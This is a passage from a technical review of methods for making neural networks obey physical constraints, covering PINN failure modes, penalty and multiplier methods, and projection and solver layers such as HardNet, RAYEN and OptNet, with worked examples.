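A physics-informed neural network (PINN) that has no measurements depends on penalties for everything it learns. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, found that such networks fail on surprisingly easy problems. One was the convection equation,

∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0

which moves a pattern along at speed β without changing its shape. Starting from a sine wave, the exact solution is sin(x − βt). The relative error of the trained network was 75% at β = 20, 90% at β = 30 and 96% at β = 40.

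Raising the penalty weight made the loss more rugged and harder to minimise, and lowering it produced networks that did not satisfy the equation. The same network succeeded with a different training schedule, so it was not too small. Krishnapriyan and colleagues first trained it at a low β, then raised β in steps, starting each time from the weights they had just trained. This cut the error at β = 30 from 90% to 2%. For an equation that combines reaction and diffusion, they trained on one short time interval after another, which cut the error from 93% to about 2%.

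Researchers first blamed an imbalance between the terms of the loss. According to Krishnapriyan and colleagues, Sifan Wang, Yujun Teng and Paris Perdikaris argued in 2020 that the gradients of the terms differ too much in size, and proposed adjusting the terms' weights during training. Basir and Senocak (2022), in *Critical Investigation of Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks*, also blamed the mismatched scales of the boundary loss and the equation loss.

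Later work has largely solved these test problems. In *FP64 is All You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) traced the failures to rounding. The usual optimiser for PINNs, L-BFGS, stops when its steps change the result by less than 10⁻⁷. In single precision, the default in machine learning, numbers near 1 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so small but useful changes disappear and the optimiser stops too early. When Xu and colleagues switched a failed network to double precision and continued training, the error fell steeply without the loss first rising, so no barrier separated the wrong solution from the right one. At β = 50, double precision reduced the relative error from 0.69 to 0.006.

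Andersen and Matsubara dispute this explanation in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* (2026). They plotted the residual, the amount by which the network fails to satisfy the equation, and found that it was close to zero at the sampled points but large between them. The network had made the penalty small without solving the equation. This also happened in double precision when they reduced the grid for a wave equation to 12 × 12 points. Xu and colleagues had used 101 × 101 points, which left much less room between points for the network to go wrong.

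Their remedy is to also penalise the slope of the residual with respect to x and t. A residual that is small and flat at a sampled point stays small nearby. With this penalty and double precision, the relative error on the convection problem fell to about 0.000005, using 800 sampled points instead of 10,403. A standard penalty on the size of the weights also fixed the failure in single precision, though training took longer. Higher precision was therefore not necessary on that problem, and it was not enough on the small wave grid. But the results of the two papers are compatible, because a dense grid prevents overfitting and double precision then lets the optimiser finish.

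Penalty methods make the residual tiny but not zero, and they cannot rule out a larger residual at unsampled points.

### Multipliers that adjust themselves

In the example with the measurement of 3, the trouble with a fixed quadratic penalty is that its push fades near the limit. A Lagrange multiplier, μ, supplies a push that does not fade:

(y − 3)² + μ(y − 1)

The method starts with μ = 0, finds the best y for that μ, adds the violation to μ, and repeats, never letting μ fall below zero. The first answer is y = 3, which violates the constraint by 2, so μ rises to 2 and the next answer is y = 2. Then μ = 3 gives y = 1.5, and μ = 3.5 gives y = 1.25. The violation halves each time, and μ approaches 4, the value that cancels the pull of the measurement. The curvature is 2 at every step.

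The augmented Lagrangian method adds a moderate quadratic penalty to speed this up. With a penalty weight of 9, and with 18 times the violation added to μ after each round, the violation is 0.2 in the first round, 0.02 in the second and 0.002 in the third. The curvature is 20. A quadratic penalty alone would need λ = 999 and a curvature of 2,000 to reduce the violation to 0.002.

Finding the network's best weights in every round would take too long, so the program alternates. It takes a small step that lowers the loss, then a small step that raises μ if the network violates the constraint or lowers μ if the network satisfies it with room to spare. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, measured the extra training time at about 5% in one experiment and under 2% in another. They also compared the method with fixed penalty weights on a classification task that required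 an average predicted probability of at least 70% for one class. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average to within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for μ, 15 did. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the penalty weight that came closest. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight, but each attempt requires a complete training run.

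The alternation can also fail. Suppose x lies between 0 and π/2, and the task is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below 0.5, which gives x = π/6. A fixed weighted sum, cos x + c · sin x, never has its minimum there, because it is concave on this interval and so its minimum is at an endpoint. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. If c is above 1, it is at 0, which satisfies the limit but makes cos x larger than necessary. Plain multiplier updates also fail to converge on this problem. Ramirez and colleagues had to damp them, and then recovered the right answer at every limit they tried.

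If a constraint covers a continuous range of inputs, either each sampled point needs its own multiplier or a second network has to supply the multipliers. Neither approach guarantees that the constraint holds between the sampled points.

### Penalties on slopes and constraint drift

A penalty can act on a network's derivatives as well as its values. A hinge penalty is positive only when a derivative is on the wrong side of its limit. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Solving Derivative-Constrained PDEs* (Hoshisashi, Phelan and Barucca, 2026) uses this idea in its DC-PINNs. For a heated rod with cold ends, the constraints are that the temperature never rises over time and that its profile along the rod never curves upwards. The loss has terms for the starting temperature, the ends, the heat equation and each inequality.

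DC-PINNs adjust two sets of weights during training. Each sampled point has a weight that grows faster where the error is larger. Each term of the loss also has a weight, which grows faster when the term's gradient is small compared with the others, so that no term dominates. On the rod, a plain PINN had a temperature error of 0.013. A hinge penalty with fixed weights reduced it to 0.010, and self-adjusting weights reduced it to 0.002. The error in the curvature fell from 0.68 to 0.52 and then to 0.09, so most of the improvement came from adjusting the weights.

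An augmented Lagrangian version of the PINN did far worse, with a temperature error of 0.463. A network that returned zero everywhere would have had an error of 0.467. Zero satisfies the heat equation, the boundary conditions at the cold ends and both inequalities, and misses only the starting temperature, so this network met the constraints almost perfectly but gave a useless answer. On flow past a cylinder, DC-PINNs were no more accurate than a plain PINN in velocity, only slightly better on the pressure constraint, and took roughly 1.5 to 2 times as long to train.

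A hinge penalty becomes zero as soon as the network satisfies the constraint, but the data term still affects training. If noisy data favour a slight dip that violates the constraint, the next steps bring the dip back, and the penalty removes it again. This cycle repeats until training stops, possibly while the constraint is violated. Wiedemann and colleagues call this constraint drift. It can also happen with multipliers, because they fall to zero where the constraint is satisfied with room to spare.

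Their remedy is a neural slack variable, a second network s(x) whose output cannot be negative. If the slope f′(x) has to be positive, the loss gains the term

½ · average of (f′(x) − s(x))²

As the two networks train together, the slack network s moves towards the slopes that fit the data, and f′ moves towards a curve that is never negative. If s could match any curve perfectly, it would equal f′ wherever f′ is non-negative, and the term would reduce to an ordinary quadratic penalty. A small network cannot match f′ perfectly, so some mismatch remains and the term keeps constraining the slope after the violations have gone. A slack network that is too small restricts the fit, and one that is too large makes training unstable.

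Wiedemann and colleagues tested this by fitting a curve to 100 noisy observations. The fitted curve had to rise everywhere, but the target deliberately included a nearly flat, slightly falling section in the middle. They enforced the slope constraint at 200 points, checked it at 10,000, and repeated the training 100 times.

| Method | Runs with no violation found, out of 100 | Average worst violation of the slope | Average error on the data |
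|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 | 1.2 | 0.078 |
| Linear penalty | 2 | 0.0003 | 0.092 |
| Lagrange multipliers | 2 | 0.0017 | 0.091 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 73 | 0.0002 | 0.093 |
| Neural slack variable | 100 | 0 | 0.096 |
| Network that rises by construction | 100 | 0 | 0.085 |

Only 2 runs with the penalty passed, but the penalty reduced the worst violation by a factor of several thousand. A slope of −0.0003 would not matter in most engineering plots, but it can matter in finance, where a slight inconsistency in a price surface allows a riskless profit. Wiedemann and colleagues developed the method mainly for price surfaces. On 251 daily sets of Nasdaq-100 option prices, the slack version was the only one of three soft methods with no violations on their test grids, and it also fitted the prices best.

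A separate experiment by Wiedemann and colleagues supports the drift explanation. They trained a safety certificate for a simulated system, a task with no data term. The penalised network satisfied every condition after about 2,000 steps and then stopped changing, because no other loss term was pulling it back into violation.

The slack variable is still a soft constraint. In the convexity test, no run violated the constraint with two inputs, but every run did with four or five. Wiedemann and colleagues do not certify the slopes between grid points, and they recommend networks that satisfy the constraint by construction where such networks exist. The network of this kind in the table was also more accurate than every soft method, and it trained in 28 seconds, compared with 45 for the slack variable.

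### When a penalty is the better choice

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty is often the wrong default for a requirement that must never be violated. They object that the penalty weight takes effort to tune and that it hides the requirement. An inspector can check a rule such as "at most 1", and changing it to "at most 1.1" is a visible decision. Lowering λ from 99 to 19 has the same effect in the worked example but looks like routine tuning.

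They criticize weighted sums that add the constrained quantity itself to the loss, and explicitly exempt classical penalties on violations, such as the one in the worked example. The point about visibility applies to both. They also concede that a constraint met on the training data may fail on new data, whichever training method enforced it. Where the feasible set has a convenient structure, they recommend building the constraint in directly.

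Penalties can handle constraints that nobody has a convenient way to build into the network, because a program only has to compute the violation and its gradient. The hard layer in Min and Azizan's experiment requires constraints that are linear in the output, and it also slows down predictions. The network with the hard layer took 0.88 milliseconds to predict the whole test set, against 0.15 for the penalised network and 0.14 for the plain one. The penalised network is almost as fast as the plain one because the penalty is used only during training. The difference hardly matters for a surrogate that replaces an hour of simulation, but it may matter in a fast control loop.

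Penalties are also the natural choice when the physics is doubtful. In the worked example, suppose the measurement of 3 and the limit of 1 are each uncertain by about 1. Then λ = 1 is the right weight, and y = 2 is a sensible compromise. If the limit were uncertain by only 0.1, the right weight would be 100, the square of the ratio of the two uncertainties. A hard constraint treats the law as certain, so if the law is wrong, the network's output must be wrong too.

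Whether a physics penalty improves predictions depends on which physics it contains. García-Gutiérrez (2026), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Multi-Location ABL Wind Profiling with Minimal Instrumentation*, trained networks to predict the wind at many heights from one measurement near the ground, using laser measurements from León, Spain. One penalty came from the Ekman balance, which relates the wind to pressure, friction and the Earth's rotation. The other came from a power law relating wind speed to height, with an exponent that the network inferred.

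With plenty of training data at the target heights, neither penalty helped. All three networks, including one without physics, had an error of 1.35 to 1.36 metres per second. García-Gutiérrez then trained on heights up to 111 metres, chose the best models at 140 metres, and tested them between 170 and 300 metres. The power-law network had an error of 1.80 metres per second. The Ekman network had an error of 2.66, no better than the 2.61 of the network without physics. Because the power-law network has an extra output for the exponent, he also tested a network with that output but no penalty. Its error was 2.64, so the improvement came from the power-law penalty.

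## Which limits on output values can be met with a formula?

For many constraints on output values, a designer can replace the penalty with a fixed formula at the end of the network. The formula converts any raw numbers from the last layer into numbers that satisfy the constraint. It has no weights, so the constraint holds even if training goes badly.

### Output functions

Suppose a temperature must lie between 20 and 80 degrees. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into one between 0 and 1, so the designer can use

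y = 20 + 60·σ(z)

If a quantity only has to be positive, softplus, ln(1 + e^z), works for any z and has no upper limit.

Softmax turns raw outputs into shares of a whole by raising e to the power of each output and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose a pipe with an inflow of 10 splits into three branches, and the raw outputs are 1, 0 and −1. The powers are 2.72, 1 and 0.37, so the shares are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Multiplying these by the inflow gives outflows of 6.65, 2.45 and 0.90. The outflows add up to 10 and none can be negative, however many branches the pipe has.

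These functions approach their limits without reaching them. A temperature of exactly 80 degrees would need an infinite z, and learning slows as z grows because the slope of the sigmoid falls from 0.25 at z = 0 to 0.007 at z = 5. ReLU can return exactly zero, but its slope is zero when the raw output is negative, so those examples contribute no gradient through that output.

Softmax can also keep an output inside any convex region with flat sides. *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks* (Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues, 2020) uses the softmax outputs as weights on the region's corners. In one example, a network locates the nose in a photo and must place it inside a given triangle. The network returns three raw numbers, which softmax turns into weights. The predicted position is the weighted average of the three corners, which always lies in the triangle. The triangle can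 differ from photo to photo because its corners are an additional input.

The network needs a raw output for each corner, and there can be too many corners. Limiting each of 20 outputs to a range, for example, makes a box with 2²⁰ corners, more than a million.

### Completion

Many physical laws fix totals of quantities that can be positive or negative. Completion, unlike softmax, can handle these totals. The network predicts some outputs, and the constraint equations determine the rest, as in y₂ = x − y₁ for the pipe.

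In *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (2019), Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues applied this to climate models. A global climate model is too coarse to simulate individual clouds, so they trained a network to stand in for a detailed cloud simulation in each column of air. The network takes 304 numbers describing the column and returns 216, including heating and moistening rates at 30 heights. Four conservation laws apply to each column, covering energy, water and two kinds of radiation. Over decades, a small spurious energy source could exceed the warming effect of greenhouse gases.

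The network predicts all but four of the 216 outputs, and a final layer computes those four by solving the four laws. The loss covers all 216, so errors in the four computed outputs also affect training. After training on 42 million columns, the network satisfied the laws to about a billionth of a percent. Its mean squared error was within 3% of the best unconstrained network's.

The computed outputs had systematically larger errors than the predicted ones because, in completion, a computed output combines the errors of all the others. If 29 predicted heating rates have independent errors of 1 unit each, the thirtieth has an error of about √29, or 5.4 units. Beucler and colleagues found that giving the errors of the computed outputs more weight in the loss corrects this.

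Enforcing energy conservation made the network better at predicting the combined heating and moistening term in the energy law, but not the individual parts of that term or rainfall. Beucler and colleagues also warn that obeying the laws does not guarantee good predictions for a much warmer climate.

Completion requires equations that are linear in the computed outputs, but a change of variables can often make a nonlinear equation linear. For example, if two positive outputs must satisfy y₁y₂ = x, the network can work with their logarithms, which must add up to ln x.

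A more serious problem is that the right output to compute may depend on the input. Min and Azizan give the example

x·y₁ + (x − 1)·y₂ = 1

The equation fixes y₂ at −1 when x = 0 and y₁ at 1 when x = 1. In each case it leaves the other output free, so the network has to predict that one. Whichever output the formula computes, it divides by zero at one of these inputs. It also magnifies prediction errors near that input. For example, if it computes y₂, an error of 0.01 in y₁ at x = 0.99 becomes an error of 0.99 in y₂.

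### Projection onto one limit

Instead of loading the whole correction onto one output, a projection layer spreads it. Take a single linear limit, aᵀy ≤ b, where a is a list of coefficients and aᵀy is the sum of each coefficient times its output. Let f be the raw output. If f satisfies the limit, the layer leaves it alone. If not, the nearest permitted point lies on the boundary, aᵀy = b, and the shortest way there is perpendicular to the boundary, which is the direction of a. So the answer has the form f − t·a for some number t. Putting this into the boundary equation gives

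aᵀf − t·‖a‖² = b

where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. Solving for t, and setting it to zero if f already satisfies the limit, gives

P(f) = f − a·max(0, aᵀf − b)/‖a‖²

In Min and Azizan's example from the start of the report, the first output must be at least x times the second, or −y₁ + x·y₂ ≤ 0, so a = (−1, x) and b = 0. At x = 1, the raw output (3, 5) gives aᵀf = 2 and ‖a‖² = 2, so t = 1 and the corrected output is (3 + 1, 5 − 1) = (4, 4). The energy layer that kept the chaotic rollouts bounded uses the same formula, which turns a predicted rate of +1 into −0.75 when a = 4 and b = −3.

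For an equation, the layer has to correct errors in both directions, so the max drops out:

P(f) = f − a·(aᵀf − b)/‖a‖²

Suppose a network predicts flows of 3 and 5 that must total 10. Then a = (1, 1) and ‖a‖² = 2. The total is 2 too low, so the formula raises each flow by 1 and returns (4, 6). Completion would keep the 3 and return (3, 7), which is further from the raw output. The formula also works for the equation on which completion fails, because the formula's denominator, x² + (x − 1)², is never less than 0.5.

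Which point is nearest depends on the units. If y₁ is in kilograms and y₂ in tonnes, the total in kilograms is y₁ + 1000·y₂, and the formula applies almost all of the correction to y₂. It is therefore important to put the outputs on comparable scales first, as Beucler and colleagues did with their climate variables.

### Several limits at once

A correction for one limit can break another. If the raw flows are 0.5 and 11.5, the total is 2 too high, and subtracting 1 from each gives (−0.5, 10.5), which has a negative flow. With several limits, the nearest permitted point generally has no simple formula, but a point that satisfies them all may still have one. Min and Azizan's layer, HardNet-Aff, handles limits of the form bₗ ≤ Ay ≤ bᵤ, where each row of A holds the coefficients of one limited quantity:

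P(f) = f + A⁺·[max(0, bₗ − Af) − max(0, Af − bᵤ)]

A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹

The square bracket lists how far each limited quantity falls short of its lower limit or exceeds its upper one. The matrix A⁺ translates these amounts into changes in the outputs. It works because A times A⁺ is the identity matrix, so multiplying the formula by A gives

A·P(f) = Af + shortfall − excess

Each limited quantity that violated a limit therefore moves to that limit, and those already within their limits keep their values. Correcting one violation therefore never causes another.

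For the pipe with an inflow of 10, the rows of A are (1, 1), with both limits equal to 10, and (1, 0), with limits of 0 and 10. Together, these limits also prevent y₂ from being negative. For the raw output (0.5, 11.5), the layer keeps y₁ at 0.5 and lowers y₂ to 9.5 to bring the total to 10, although the nearest permitted point is (0, 10).

The formula works only if at least one output vector satisfies all the limits and the rows of A are independent, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. A therefore can't have more rows than the network has outputs, though each row can have both a lower and an upper limit.

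This rules out some simple problems, including one that softmax handles easily. If three outflows must add up to a given total and none can be negative, the constraints take four rows for three outputs, and no rewriting reduces them to three.

The layer does not cost the network any approximation power. Min and Azizan's proof starts from a true function t(x) that satisfies the limits and a raw network f(x) within ε of it. Because t satisfies the limits, f can violate them only to the extent that it differs from t, so the violations are at most ‖A‖·ε, where ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch a vector. The layer multiplies the violations by A⁺, so each of the two correction terms moves the output by at most ‖A⁺‖·‖A‖·ε. In total,

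distance from P(f) to t ≤ (1 + 2·‖A⁺‖·‖A‖)·ε

If A varies continuously with x over a closed and bounded range, the factor in brackets never exceeds some number K. To get within δ of the true function, it is enough for the raw network to be within δ/K of it, and such a network exists by the ordinary approximation theorem.

The factor is 3 for the single row (1, 1) and about 400 for the almost parallel rows (1, 0) and (1, 0.01). The theorem still holds in the second case, but the layer can turn a small raw error into a large final one. Moving the output to the truly nearest permitted point avoids this when the feasible set is convex (contains the straight line between any two of its points). Min and Azizan prove that this projection never moves the output further from t.

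### Two tests of HardNet

Min and Azizan tested the layer in a network trained to approximate an optimisation solver. Each problem had 100 unknowns, 50 equations and 50 inequalities, which is the most constraints the conditions allow. The input set the right-hand sides of the equations, and the network had to return the unknowns that minimise a given objective. They used the objective as the loss, so they could train on 10,000 inputs without solving any of the problems. The table gives the average objective, where lower is better, and the time to solve the whole test set.

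| Method | Objective | Meets all constraints | Time (ms) | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional solver | −14.28 | yes | 1,182 | – |
| Plain network | −27.43 | no | 0.3 | 78 |
| Network with penalty | −13.13 | no | 0.4 | 78 |
| DC3 | −12.57 | yes | 9.6 | 3,607 |
| HardNet | −14.10 | yes | 6.7 | 1,344 |

The plain network's objective is far below the true minimum only because its outputs violate the constraints. DC3, which Priya Donti, David Rolnick and Zico Kolter published in 2021, uses completion for the equations and then repeated correction steps for the inequalities. HardNet came within 1.3% of the solver's objective and ran about 177 times faster than the solver. It took 17 times as long to train as the plain network, so the layer saves time only if there are many such problems to solve.

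The other test was the simulated vehicle that has to avoid two obstacles. A limit on where the vehicle goes is not a limit on the network's output, which is a steering command, so a conversion is necessary. Let h be a measure of clearance that is positive outside an obstacle's safety zone and zero at its edge. The rule

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

lets the vehicle approach quickly while it is far away and forces it to slow its approach as h shrinks, so that h never drops below zero. For this vehicle, dh/dt depends linearly on the command, so the rule is a linear limit on the output, with coefficients that change with the vehicle's position.

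HardNet never broke this rule. The penalised network had a lower cost (480 against 519) but did break it. Its path still appeared to miss the obstacles, because the rule is stricter than not hitting them. A conventional safety filter, which changes each command from a hand-designed controller as little as possible, also had no violations, but its cost was 948.3. The filter handles one moment at a time, while training lets the network lower the cost of the whole trip.

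### When limits outnumber outputs

Zhao and colleagues' CAffNet removes HardNet's condition on the rows of A. It relies on the fact that, in a region with flat sides, a few limits are enough to determine some part of the boundary, however many limits there are in total. If the raw output violates a limit, the layer goes through every group of limits no larger than the number of outputs and computes a point where all the limits in the group hold with equality. It then discards the points that violate any other limit and returns the nearest of the rest. Zhao and colleagues prove that at least one point always remains if the feasible set is not empty.

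The nearest point on a side of the region is not always the best one for the task, so a second network learns a shift along the side.

The number of groups CAffNet must try grows quickly with the number of limits and outputs. In one test, a network had to solve optimisation problems with 5 unknowns, 3 equations and 5 inequalities. Counting each equation as two inequalities gives 11 limits and 1,023 groups. CAffNet had no violations, and its average objective was −0.343, against −0.349 for a conventional solver. It took 1.3 seconds on the test set, compared with 0.002 for HardNet and 26 for the solver. HardNet missed nearly all the equations, by about 0.008 on average, as expected with 8 constraints on 5 outputs. A lighter version of CAffNet, which tries only the smallest and largest groups, was equally accurate and took 0.7 seconds. With 20 limits on 10 outputs, the full version would have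 to try more than 600,000 groups.

CAffNet's output can also jump. When two surviving points are equally near, a tiny change in the input can switch the output from one to the other. These jumps can cause problems for a controller and would make CAffNet unsuitable as a surrogate when derivatives matter.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a vehicle with the layer added only after training. It got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal. When they trained the network with the layer in place, the vehicle reached its goal without a collision. The raw network evidently has to adapt to the correction during training.

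### Moving along a ray

Another way to keep the output inside a convex region is to start from a point inside it and limit how far the output can move. Konstantinov and Utkin (2023), in *A New Computationally Simple Approach for Implementing Neural Networks*, fix a point p inside the region and let the network return a direction r and a number s. The layer computes the distance from p to the boundary in the direction r, then moves the fraction σ(s) of that distance.

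Suppose two flows must not be negative and may total at most 10, and let p = (2, 2) and r = (1, 2). The total at p is 4, and each step of r adds 3, so the ray reaches the limit after two steps, at (4, 6). The other limits don't matter because the ray moves away from them. If σ(s) is 0.5, the output is halfway from p to the edge, at (3, 4).

For a linear limit aᵀy ≤ b, the distance from a point p to the edge along a direction r is (b − aᵀp)/(aᵀr). With several limits, the distance is the smallest positive result. Each extra limit adds one division, and the vectors a don't need to be linearly independent. For a limit with squares in it, such as a circle, the quadratic formula gives the distance. Equations need a first step that rewrites the outputs so that they can change only in directions that keep the equations true.

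*RAYEN* (Tordesillas, Klemm and colleagues, 2023) uses the same geometry for a wider range of convex limits, including conditions on the eigenvalues of matrices. The network outputs a step from the interior point, and the layer cuts the step at the edge if it would leave the region. For example, a step of (3, 6) from (2, 2) would end at (4, 6) instead of (5, 8). Imposing 1,000 quadratic limits on 1,000 outputs added 8 milliseconds. Tordesillas and colleagues also used the layer to keep a four-legged robot's motors within their limits, in simulation and on the real robot.

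Both methods need a point inside the region. For a fixed region, a program can find this point once, before training. If the region changes with the input, the point has to change too, and Min and Azizan regard this as the main obstacle to using such methods for input-dependent limits. Rescaling sometimes solves the problem. For example, the permitted outflows of a pipe at an inflow of 40 are 40 times those at an inflow of 1, so a network can predict outflows for an inflow of 1 and multiply them by the real inflow.

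General layers are not always better than simple output functions. When Konstantinov and Utkin trained networks to recognise 40 people in photos, using the usual classification loss, the networks with softmax learned faster than those with their layer.

### Lost gradients at the limits

The main objection to projection layers is that the training gradient can be zero while the output is still wrong. Suppose y₁ must be at least y₂, and the right answer is (5, 3), well inside the permitted region. If the raw output is (3, 5), the layer returns (4, 4), which has a squared error of 2. Whenever the raw output breaks this rule, the layer replaces both numbers with their average, so raising either raw number slightly raises both outputs by half as much. Here, that moves the first output closer to its target and the second equally further away. The gradient is therefore zero, and training on this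 example stops at (4, 4).

In general, where an output violates a limit, the layer removes the part of the gradient that points across the limit and keeps the part that runs along it. If the output violates every limit and there are as many limits as outputs, the layer removes the whole gradient.

This does no harm for equations. Both the layer's answer and the right answer satisfy the equation, so their difference has no component perpendicular to the surface the equation defines. The objection applies only to inequalities, and only when the raw output is outside the region and the right answer is strictly inside.

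Min and Azizan reproduced the problem with a small network and a limit of 0.9 on its second output. The network stalled when they trained it on a single example with a small step size. It recovered when they added a second example, because both examples share the same weights and the second still had a gradient. A step size ten times larger also prevented the stall. Min and Azizan conclude that stalls are rare in practice, where networks train on many examples at a time. As a precaution, they suggest training without the layer for the first few rounds, with a penalty on violations, so that most raw outputs are inside the region when the layer is added. They did this in the optimisation test.

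*Soft-Radial Projection* replaces the clipping itself. Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, move along a ray from an interior point, like RAYEN, but never quite reach the edge. Take a single output that must lie between −1 and 1, with the interior point at 0. A clipping layer turns raw outputs of 2, 3 and 10 all into 1. One version of the soft layer multiplies the clipped value by

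0.5 + 0.5·u²/(u² + 1)

where u is the raw output, and returns 0.9, 0.95 and 0.995. Different raw outputs always give different answers, so the gradient never disappears completely. Schneider and Kuhn prove this for convex regions in any number of dimensions, apart from isolated kinks where the slope is undefined, and they prove that the network keeps its approximation power.

The soft layer's gradient can still become very small, as a sigmoid's can. In this example it is 0.08 at a raw output of 2 and 0.001 at 10. The layer also changes raw outputs that were already permitted (0.5 becomes 0.3), so it has to be present during training.

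Schneider and Kuhn compared the layers on two tasks. One was to distribute a fleet of cars over 150 city zones, with a cap on each zone. Networks with nearest-point projection served 72% of the demand, while those with HardNet, RAYEN or the soft layer all served 84%. Clipping alone does not explain the difference, because RAYEN clips too. A likely reason is that RAYEN loses the gradient only along the ray, whereas nearest-point projection loses it in one direction for every independent active limit, which can be many directions with 150 zones.

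The other task was to divide money among 11 investments, with at most 25% in each. Measured by average return divided by its variability, the soft layer scored 0.70, RAYEN 0.60, HardNet 0.46 and nearest-point projection 0.44. HardNet was at a disadvantage because the total and the 11 caps make 12 constraint rows for 11 outputs, and Schneider and Kuhn had to add a correction to make its answers feasible. HardNet's scores also varied widely between runs.

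*Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* (2026) keeps nearest-point projection and makes it easier to train with. The projection has no ordinary derivative at its kinks, so the paper supplies a substitute that is quick to compute and proves that the widely used optimiser Adam converges with it. Such proofs usually show that training reaches a point where the gradient is zero. A stalled network is already at such a point, so the result does not settle the objection that training can stall.

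For a surrogate, the choice between clipping and a soft layer depends on where the true values lie. If a concentration decays to exactly zero, its lower limit, a clipping layer can return the exact value, while a soft layer always returns slightly more. If the true values stay well away from the limits, a soft layer loses little accuracy and avoids the stalled training that clipping can cause.

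## What can be done when the allowed outputs have no simple formula?

Formulas cover small sets of linear constraints and convex regions with a known interior point, but many constraints fit neither description. Three nonnegative outflows that must add up to a given total have too many constraints for HardNet. Many physical relationships are also nonlinear. For example, the sulphur leaving a blending tank is the product of two outputs, flow and concentration.

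A layer can still search for a permitted point. It takes the raw output f and solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖y − f‖² over all y in the feasible set S(x)

The output is the allowed point nearest to f, which a program must find by repeated approximation at every prediction. Training also needs the derivative of that output with respect to f.

### Solvers as layers

Brandon Amos and Zico Kolter pioneered such layers with OptNet, published in 2017. OptNet solves quadratic programs, which have a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Finding the nearest point that satisfies a set of linear constraints is one example.

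OptNet uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that hold at the best point and can be read as a balance of forces. The raw output pulls the point towards itself, each equality constraint can push or pull at right angles to its own surface, and an inequality constraint can push only if the point touches its limit. In the pipe with an inflow of 10, the nearest permitted point to the raw output (0.5, 11.5) is (0, 10). The raw output pulls this point by (0.5, 1.5), the balance y₁ + y₂ = 10 contributes (−1.5, −1.5), and the limit y₁ ≥ 0 contributes (1, 0), which add up to zero. The limit y₂ ≥ 0 contributes nothing because y₂ is 10.

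The solver approaches the answer step by step because nobody knows in advance which limits the answer will touch, and 50 inequalities allow 2⁵⁰ combinations. In 2019 Akshay Agrawal and colleagues extended the idea from quadratic programs to general convex problems. Min and Azizan propose HardNet-Cvx, a version of HardNet that calls a solver of this type for convex limits. The drawback, as Mohammadi and colleagues point out, is that every forward pass has to solve an optimisation problem, in both training and use.

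### Differentiating the answer instead of the steps

Take a layer with one output that minimises ½(y − f)² + ¼y⁴, which keeps y near f but discourages large values. Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives

y + y³ = f

At f = 10 the answer is y = 2, though a program needs several rounds of approximation to find it.

The simplest way to get the slope dy/df is to apply automatic differentiation to every round. This is called unrolling, and it has to keep every intermediate result in memory until the backward pass. Implicit differentiation uses only the fact that the final answer satisfies the equation. Differentiating both sides with respect to f gives

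(1 + 3y²) · dy/df = 1

so at y = 2 the slope is 1/13, however many rounds the forward pass took. With many outputs, the bracket becomes a matrix and the division becomes a system of linear equations, which the program solves once. Iftakher and colleagues describe both methods for their own layer. They chose unrolling for its simplicity, and recommend the implicit method where memory is short.

The shortcut is valid only if the forward pass has converged. If the solver had stopped at y = 1.9, the formula would give 1/11.83, a slope about 10% too high.

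### DC3: complete, then correct

DC3, the 2021 method from the HardNet test, looks for any permitted point instead of the nearest one. After completion, it takes gradient steps that reduce the squared violation of the inequalities, recomputing the completed outputs each time so the equations still hold.

Suppose the network predicts y₁ = 12 for the pipe with an inflow of 10. Completion gives y₂ = −2. The squared violation is (y₁ − 10)², which has a slope of 4 at y₁ = 12, so a correction with a step size of 0.1 lowers y₁ by 0.4 and returns (11.6, −1.6). Each step removes a fifth of the remaining violation, so y₂ is still −0.21 after the default ten steps.

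A step size of 0.5 would have reached the limit in one step, but a step size of 4 would have moved y₁ to −4, then to 28, and farther from the limit with each step. The right step size and number of steps depend on the problem. The equations hold exactly if the program can solve them for the completed outputs, which may take a root-finding routine if the equations are nonlinear. For the inequalities, DC3 is proven to converge only when the constraints are linear, and even then a finite number of steps may leave a violation. DC3 also adds a penalty to the training loss, partly so that the network's outputs are close to the permitted region when the correction starts.

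### Πnet: a flat part and a box

Two kinds of constraint are easy to project onto on their own. A set of linear equations has the closed formula from the previous section, and a box, which limits each number separately, only requires clipping. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) splits the feasible set into these two parts.

A limit on a combination of outputs, such as y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ 8, fits neither the flat part nor the box directly. Πnet adds a variable u and requires u = y₁ + 2y₂, which goes in the flat part, and u ≤ 8, which goes in the box. Other convex limits, such as a cap on the length of a vector, split in a similar way, with a simple curved set replacing part of the box.

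Πnet then alternates between the parts by the Douglas–Rachford method, which keeps a running point s. With convenient values for the method's two tuning constants, a round for the original outputs is

a = the point of the flat part nearest to s

b = (2a − s + f) / 2, clipped to the box

s ← s + (b − a)

The second line includes the raw output f to keep the answer close to f. The extra variables have no raw output, so for them b is 2a − s, clipped.

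In the pipe example, the starting s is the raw output (0.5, 11.5). Its total is 2 too high, so a = (−0.5, 10.5). The second line gives (−0.5, 10.5) again, and clipping turns it into b = (0, 10.5). Adding b − a to the running point s gives (1, 11.5). The next two rounds give a = (−0.25, 10.25) and a = (−0.125, 10.125). The negative flow halves every round, reaching about −0.001 after ten rounds and about −0.000001 after twenty.

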